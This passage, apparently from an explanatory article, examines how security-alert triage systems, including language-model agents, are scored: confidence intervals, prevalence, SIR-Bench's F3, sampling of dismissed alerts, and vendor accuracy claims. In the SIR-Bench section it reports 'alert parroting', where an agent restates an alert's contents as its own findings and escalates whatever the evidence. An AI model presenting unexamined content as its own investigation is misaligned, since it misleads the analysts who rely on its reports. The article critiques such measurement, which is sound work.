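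The false-alarm figures in this table are uncertain. Direct-Prompt's are based on one false positive among 1,022 benign alerts. Its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.55%, so its precision at 0.1% prevalence could be between 0.10 and 0.78. A test meant to predict precision in a queue where attacks are rare needs many thousands of benign alerts, even if it has enough attacks.

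### Confidence intervals for recall

Recall has its own uncertainty, which depends on the number of attacks in the test and not on the total number of alerts. Tsegai and colleagues use the Wilson interval for rates. If r is the recall measured on n attacks, the 95% interval is

(r + z² / 2n ± z × √(r × (1 − r) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n), with z = 1.96

For AIDA's 218 of 225, the Wilson interval is 93.7% to 98.5%, so it may miss between 1.5% and 6.3% of such alerts. For Direct-Prompt, the interval is 53% to 66%. The simpler textbook interval, r ± 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n), is unreliable when r is near 100%. Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on a second simulated attack, where it found 19 of 20 attack alerts. For that result, the textbook interval has an upper limit of 105%, while the Wilson interval is 76% to 99%.

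A perfect score also has a confidence interval. If a system catches all n attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 / n. Gemma caught all 54 attacks, so its true miss rate could be as high as about one in 18.

All these intervals assume that the alerts are independent, but alerts from one scan are not. If a model recognises one request from the scanning tool, it will probably recognise the next hundred. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses this problem for groups of related test questions. In the extreme case where a model gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong, each group counts as one observation. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing model evaluations, therefore resamples whole groups to estimate uncertainty.

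ALERT-BENCH has only four groups of attack alerts, one for each stage of the attack. AIDA found 124 of 126 directory-scanning alerts, 93 of 94 WordPress-scanning alerts, none of three alerts from a scan for running services, and one of two from the attempt to gain administrator rights. Its recall is 0.97 over all these alerts but 0.62 when averaged over the four stages. Two or three alerts are far too few to judge a stage by, as Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge. But the interval of 93.7% to 98.5% reflects how well AIDA recognises two kinds of web scan, and is weak evidence of its recall on attacks in general.

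The comparison between the systems is more reliable because both judged the same alerts. AIDA caught 86 attack alerts that Direct-Prompt missed, and Direct-Prompt caught two that AIDA missed. A paired test such as McNemar's uses only the alerts on which two systems disagree, and a split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance, at least in this scenario.

### SIR-Bench and an F3 without precision

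*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) replays attacks in cloud accounts, starting from 129 patterns in the security-response records of Amazon Web Services. For each pattern, a program sets up a similar cloud environment and carries out the attack there, so that Amazon's logging service records real events. A language model then writes variations with different names, regions and timing, and security engineers reject about 15% of them. The benign cases are activities that look suspicious but have an innocent explanation, such as files that a company made public on purpose.

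The experiments used 475 attacks and 319 benign cases. Over ten runs, Begimher and colleagues' own agent found 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14, and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the benign cases, raising 85 false alarms. The researchers combine the two rates into an "F3" of 0.942.

The usual F3 combines recall with precision. This one combines recall with specificity, which the researchers call a "precision proxy". Avoiding precision makes sense here because 60% of the cases are attacks. A system that escalated everything would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.60. The ordinary F3 weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, so that system would score 0.94, and even a perfect system would score only 0.06 higher.

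A second problem with the printed formula is that it gives specificity the extra weight, because it multiplies recall by nine in the denominator, where the F-beta formula multiplies the other quantity. The table compares the versions. For human analysts, it uses the midpoints of the ranges the researchers take from operational data, 85–90% detection and 70–80% rejection.

| Version of F3 | Agent | Human analysts | Escalate everything |
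|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and specificity, recall weighted | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Recall and specificity, as printed | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Recall and precision, recall weighted | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The published scores of 0.942 for the agent and about 0.86 for humans fit the first row, so the swapped terms are probably a typing error. But under the printed formula, human analysts would score slightly higher than the agent. Under the ordinary F3, the analysts would score lower than a program that labels alerts without reading them.

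The first version ignores prevalence, so it also doesn't reflect the workload. In a queue of 100,000 alerts with 100 attacks, the agent would escalate 97 attacks and about 26,600 benign alerts, yet its F3 under the first version would still be 0.94. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026), a study of malware triage, uses balanced accuracy, which also ignores prevalence but is easier to interpret.

The breakdown by attack type doesn't quite match the reported total either. Applying each category's rejection rate to its benign cases gives 100 false alarms, not 85, and an overall rejection rate of 69%. The recall figures do agree with the total. The interval for 461 of 475 attacks is 95.1% to 98.2%, but it is too narrow for the same reason as in ALERT-BENCH. The 794 cases are variations on 129 patterns, and an agent that fails on one version of an attack may well fail on other versions.

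### Checking whether a verdict rests on evidence

An agent can correctly escalate an attack without investigating, because that kind of alert usually is an attack. Begimher and colleagues call a related failure "alert parroting", where the agent repeats the alert's contents as if they were its own findings. They measure how much the agent discovered on its own.

For every case, engineers list the facts that a good investigation should establish and mark those missing from the alert as novel. If an alert reports stolen credentials, a novel finding might be which storage folders the thief opened. Novel coverage is the share of these findings that appear in the agent's report. The published figure for attack cases is 41.9%, with an average of 5.67 novel findings per case.

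A program compares each listed finding with every claim in the report and counts a match if their ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap, is above 0.42. The researchers chose 0.42 because it agreed best with human judgements, 91.3% of the time. Agreement on new reports would probably be a little lower, since they tuned the threshold on those judgements. They had first tried an LLM judge, but the human annotators often disagreed with it.

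As usual, word overlap can accept a wrong finding and reject a correct one. If the listed finding is "credentials were used to assume role BackupAdmin", a report that says "credentials were used to assume role AuditReader" scores 0.86 and counts as a match, although it names the wrong role. "The stolen keys gave access to BackupAdmin" is correct, but scores 0.29 and counts as a miss.

The overall coverage of 41.9% also looks too high. The four categories have coverage of 41.9%, 35.7%, 25.2% and 18.0%, so their average must be below 41.9%. Weighted by the number of attacks, it is about 34%. The paper also reports that 68.4% of cases reached five or more novel findings but only 64.6% reached three or more, which is impossible because any case with five findings also has three. The category figures suggest about 45% for five or more.

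Even so, the measure adds information that recall does not. For attacks that run malicious files, the agent found 96.3% of the attacks but only 18.0% of the novel findings, and it escalated more than half of the benign cases. The log records calls to Amazon's services but not what happens inside a machine, so the agent had little to discover. It seems to have escalated most of these alerts whatever the evidence. High recall obtained that way doesn't show that the agent investigated well, although escalating may be the right policy when the logs contain so little evidence.

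*OpenSec* (2026) tests agents that respond to simulated incidents. It records the share of containment actions that an agent took only after fetching trusted evidence about the target. The four models in its main test named the right threat whenever they acted, but they also acted against the wrong targets, which a score for detection alone would not have shown.

### What the simulations leave out

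Simulated benign activity is often easy to recognise. Of the 1,022 benign alerts in ALERT-BENCH, 433 report a successful mail login and 25 report an antivirus update. Many security teams would turn off the rules that raise these alerts. Harder cases from real queues, such as an administrator's script that behaves like malware, are rare in the benchmark, so the false-positive rates of 0.1% for Direct-Prompt and 1.2% for AIDA would probably be higher on other networks. The benign cases in SIR-Bench were chosen to look suspicious, which may partly explain why its agent wrongly escalated 27% of them.

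The number of attack alerts also depends on how the simulated attacker behaves. *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2023) describes eight versions of the attack behind ALERT-BENCH. Wazuh raised 32,302 alerts in the version that Tsegai and colleagues used for their main test and 560,265 in another, partly because the attacker there scanned more thoroughly. A noisy scan adds thousands of easy positives, which raises both prevalence and recall, while the steps that do the damage may produce one or two alerts.

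Prevalence can differ even within one version. In the data that Uetz and colleagues prepared from the main scenario, 7,661 of 23,116 Wazuh alerts (33%) belong to the attack, compared with 44 of 9,186 alerts (about 0.5%) from Suricata, a program that watches network traffic. Another simulated attack caused only two of about 130,000 Suricata alerts. Uetz and colleagues left that set out because scores based on two attack alerts would have been too unstable.

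## Measurements in working security operations centres

In a live queue, unlike a replay, nobody knows which alerts belong to an attack until an analyst investigates, and analysts mostly investigate what the system escalates. A team can calculate precision from these investigations, but recall also requires the number of attacks among the alerts the system dismissed, which analysts usually don't reopen.

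Security teams still discover some missed attacks. *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018), a summary of interviews with security analysts, gives the example of antivirus software on a computer catching something that a network rule should have caught. Several analysts also ran new detection rules over old data to look for past attacks. Both methods find only attacks that another tool or rule can recognise, so they give a minimum count of missed attacks.

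### Sampling dismissed alerts

A team can estimate how many attacks a system missed by reviewing a random sample of the alerts it dismissed. Suppose a system receives 100,000 alerts in a month and escalates 10,000, and analysts find 400 attacks among those. Of the 90,000 dismissed alerts, 1 in 1,000 is an attack, so the system missed 90 attacks and its recall is 400 / 490 = 0.82. The team doesn't know how many attacks were missed, so it reviews a random sample of 500 dismissed alerts.

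| Attacks in the sample | Probability | Estimated attacks missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 30% | 180 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 8% | 360 | 0.53 |

The sample will most likely contain no attacks, and the team would then estimate perfect recall. If it contains one attack, the estimate falls to 0.69, and no possible result gives the true recall of 0.82. A sample of 500 with no attacks is also compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3 / 500, or 0.6%, which would mean 540 missed attacks and a recall of 0.43.

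The team would need to review about 3,000 dismissals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one attack, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each. Estimating the miss rate to within 50% of its true value would take about 15,000 reviews.

Reviewing more of the doubtful cases helps. If 70 of the 90 missed attacks were among the 10,000 dismissals that the system was least sure about, reviewing 500 of those would uncover three or four on average. But the other 20 would be spread over 80,000 alerts that the system dismissed confidently, and a small sample of those would almost never include one.

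### A live false-negative rate of 1.36%

Sophos, which monitors security for other companies, has used samples like this on a live system. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the system, which is a conventional classifier, not a language model. It predicts whether an analyst would add an alert to an investigation, mainly from how often analysts did so for similar alerts in the past day, week and month. If the probability is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert before anyone sees it. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

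To estimate that rate, Sophos sends analysts some of the alerts that AACT would have closed. It also uses these reviews as new training labels, because a model trained on its own closures would repeat its mistakes.

The sample contains an equal number of alerts from each category. This is a sensible way to cover rare categories, but it distorts the overall error rate unless the evaluator corrects for it. Suppose AACT closes 90,000 alerts of a common type, 0.1% of them wrongly, and 1,000 of a rare type, 5% of them wrongly. If reviewers checked 500 closures of each type, they would find about 2.6% of the sample wrong, while the true share is about 0.15%. Turcotte and colleagues don't say whether they reweighted their sample, so 1.36% could be too high or too low.

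The denominator is also unclear. A false-negative rate is normally the share of alerts deserving investigation that the system closed, but checking a sample of closed alerts directly measures the share of closures that were wrong. Analysts investigated 13.5% of the alerts in the research dataset. If that share held for the live stream, the usual definition would mean about 5,700 wrongly closed alerts in six months, and the share of wrong closures would mean about 25,700. Sophos's summary, under one wrongly closed alert per customer per week, could fit either figure if it has a thousand customers.

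The consequences were smaller than either count suggests, because one attack tends to raise several alerts. In the research dataset, investigations averaged more than five alerts each. In all but two of the cases where AACT wrongly closed an alert, it left open another alert from the same security event. It missed the other two events because analysts had mislabelled alerts, and both came to light later.

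### Agreement with analysts

Sophos trains AACT to imitate its analysts and scores it against their decisions. High agreement shows that a system imitates the analysts well, including when they are wrong. If a team caught 87 of 100 attacks, which is in the range that Begimher and colleagues give for experienced analysts, a perfect copy of that team would have a recall of 1.00 against the team's labels but a true recall of 0.87. If another system caught all 100 attacks, 13 of them would be counted as false positives because the team had missed them.

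In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 full-time analysts in a European security team six cases built from the team's own alerts. They asked the analysts whether each case was a real security problem, and why. The analysts' verdicts were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. The researchers chose the cases to cover a range of difficulty, so the error rate in everyday work could be quite different.

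Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts. In a study with only 12 participants, Moosmann and colleagues found that neither expertise nor confidence was related to how well an analyst explained a decision, which is some reason to doubt this remedy.

Vendors sometimes present agreement as accuracy. Anthropic's *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, a customer story about a security-monitoring company, advertises "95% accuracy", meaning that the system agreed with top analysts in 95% of 1,000 investigations. If those analysts were right 90% of the time, the system's true accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on who was right in the 50 disagreements.

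### Microsoft's guided response

An earlier system, also not a language model, shows that how to balance precision and recall depends on what happens to the remaining cases. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a tool that suggests whether an incident (a group of related alerts) is a true positive, a false positive or a "benign positive" (real but harmless activity). Customers' analysts supplied the labels. Microsoft also released GUIDE, a public dataset of a million labelled incidents from 6,100 organisations.

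In offline tests across 12 regions, macro-averaged precision was 0.87 and recall was 0.86. For live use, Microsoft set a precision threshold of 0.9 so that analysts see only reliable suggestions, and at that threshold the tool covers 41% of incidents. Freitas and Gharib call this figure recall in their summary, but in their results they describe it as the share of incidents that get a suggestion. A high threshold makes sense here because the tool doesn't close anything. An incident without a suggestion stays in the analyst's queue, whereas an alert that AACT closes is removed from it. Freitas and Gharib say they didn't fully automate the response because that would need perhaps 99% confidence to avoid disabling important machines by mistake, and few cases reach that level.

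The tool's most important error is labelling a true positive as benign or false. The reported rate of 2.4%, described as rare, makes this error look much less common than it is. The figure is for the region that GUIDE comes from.

| Analysts' label | Tool: true positive | Tool: benign positive | Tool: false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 929 | 170 | 50 |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 |
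| False positive | 66 | 221 | 2,869 |

The 220 misjudged true positives are 2.4% of all 9,160 incidents but 19% of the 1,149 true positives, so recall on attacks is 0.81. The labels cover only incidents that analysts chose to grade, and Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that this biases the models.

### Correct alerts that need no action

Four fifths of the tool's errors involved the benign-positive label. Freitas and Gharib blame the lack of a standard definition, which leads analysts to use the label differently even within one team.

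In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) investigated what analysts mean by terms such as "false positive". They surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people in seven security operations centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, but only six considered current intrusion-detection systems inadequate. The interviews helped to explain this apparent contradiction, because analysts distinguished false alarms from benign triggers, which are correct alerts about legitimate activity.

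One interviewee described a rule that reports outdated versions of Java. The rule works as intended, but many companies knowingly run old versions, so it raises a flood of alerts that are benign triggers. Another rule looks for database attacks that contain the words "drop table", and it raised a false alarm every time a customer sold a particular kind of folding table.

The distinction can greatly change precision. Suppose a system escalates 100 alerts, of which 10 are attacks, 70 are benign triggers and 20 are false alarms.

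| What counts as correct | Precision |
|---|---|
| Attacks only | 10 / 100 = 0.10 |
| Attacks, leaving benign triggers out of the count | 10 / 30 = 0.33 |
| Attacks and benign triggers | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |

The last figure is a fair score for the detection rules, which have no information about what a company permits. The first is usually better for a triage system, since recognising permitted activity is a large part of its task. A team that wants to replace its old Java versions might still count those alerts as useful.

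The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one interviewee's estimate of the share of alarms that are false positives, most of which the paper attributes to benign triggers. Later papers cite the figure without this context. *CORTEX*, a 2025 paper on a triage system, cites the study for "false-positive rates approaching 99%", but the interviewee's figure is an estimate of one minus precision, not a false-positive rate.

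### What CORTEX counts as actionable

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this ambiguity by defining when an alert needs action. Its language-model agents sort each alert into one or more of seven workflows and check it against each workflow's conditions. For example, a new account is actionable if it has elevated privileges, and two logins are actionable if they come from places more than 500 miles apart and nobody could have travelled that far in the time between logins. The system escalates an alert if any workflow does, and otherwise labels it as a benign positive, a false positive from a flawed rule, a false positive from bad data, or undetermined.

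Written conditions make the labels more consistent, but an alert can be actionable without being an attack. For example, an employee who connects through a server in another country could meet the travel condition. Precision against these labels therefore measures whether the system follows the team's policy.

Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on stored investigations from working security teams, not on a live queue. They list recall among their metrics but don't report its value. Readers can calculate it from the false-positive rate and the F1 scores for actionable and non-actionable alerts.

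| System | Actionable F1 | Non-actionable F1 | False-positive rate | Recall, recalculated | Median time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, prompt only | 0.61 | 0.73 | 29.8% | 0.65 | 28 s |
| One model with search tools | 0.66 | 0.77 | 24.9% | 0.69 | 45 s |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 0.86 | 14.2% | 0.78 | 152 s |

The calculated share of actionable alerts is about 39% in all three rows, as expected for a shared test set. CORTEX is clearly the best of the three, but it dismissed about 22% of the alerts that needed action. If only 1% of alerts were actionable, its precision would fall from 0.78 to about 0.05.

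### Hours saved and alerts closed

Operators have published few error rates for language models that triage live alerts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes researchers building an AI assistant inside a security operations centre and notes that little documentation of such products exists beyond marketing material.

Anthropic (2026) describes a system that its own security team uses and that runs on Claude, a model the company sells. The system gives every incoming alert a verdict and a confidence score before an analyst sees it. Anthropic reports that false positives fell from about one in three alerts to 7%.

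This gain in precision is compatible with very different numbers of missed attacks. Suppose 3,000 alerts include 1,000 false positives. If the system passes on all 2,000 valid alerts and 150 false ones, 7% of what analysts see is false. If it passes on only 1,000 valid alerts and 75 false ones, the share is also 7%. Anthropic reviews the system's verdicts and tracks disagreements, but says that accuracy is harder to quantify than speed.

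Anthropic also estimates that the system saved 1,870 hours in 30 days, based on how long people would have taken to do its 12,000 queries and 27,000 tool calls. That equals about 11 people working full time. But the system makes far more calls per investigation than an analyst reasonably could, and it examines weak signals that nobody had time for before. Much of the 1,870 hours is therefore extra work, which may be valuable, rather than time the team used to spend.

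Analysts' time is worth measuring. One analyst in the 2018 interviews rated tools by the cost of the hours people spent on each tool's false positives. But by that measure, a tool that never raised an alert would be perfect. Alahmadi and colleagues also note that some centres judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which rewards hasty dismissals and can affect the labels that systems learn from.

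A count of closed alerts can make missed attacks look like reduced workload. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model tested on data with known attacks closed about 90% of the false positives, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included an attack.

Teams can also reduce alerts by adding exceptions to their detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that triage acts on individual alerts, whereas narrowing a rule is permanent. An attack that falls under an exception produces no alert, so reviewing a sample of dismissed alerts can't reveal it.

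*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) reports a more thorough live evaluation of Microsoft's newer system for ordering incidents, which doesn't use a language model. Security experts read the entire incident queues of 1,000 customer organisations without seeing the system's ranking, and listed the incidents that deserved attention first. On average, 92.8% of the system's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, compared with 52.1% when sorting by severity and 9.5% for a random order. Because the experts read everything, an urgent incident that the system ranked too low reduced its score. The labels measure urgency, though, so they don't show how many incidents were attacks.

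Freitas and colleagues also found that users kept the system's default order in 97.4% of sessions and opened alert details somewhat more often for its top ten than for the ten that severity sorting would have put first. The researchers call this evidence of behaviour, not productivity, since people tend to open whatever is at the top of a list.

A live system's misses should also be compared with what analysts miss without it. Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which large organisations received up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. If analysts examined only the other 49% and recognised 87% of the attacks there, they would catch about 43% of all attacks, assuming attacks were spread evenly across incidents. Teams look at the most suspicious incidents first, so they probably do better. Even so, a system that examines every incident and misses one attack in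 five could catch more attacks than the team did before.
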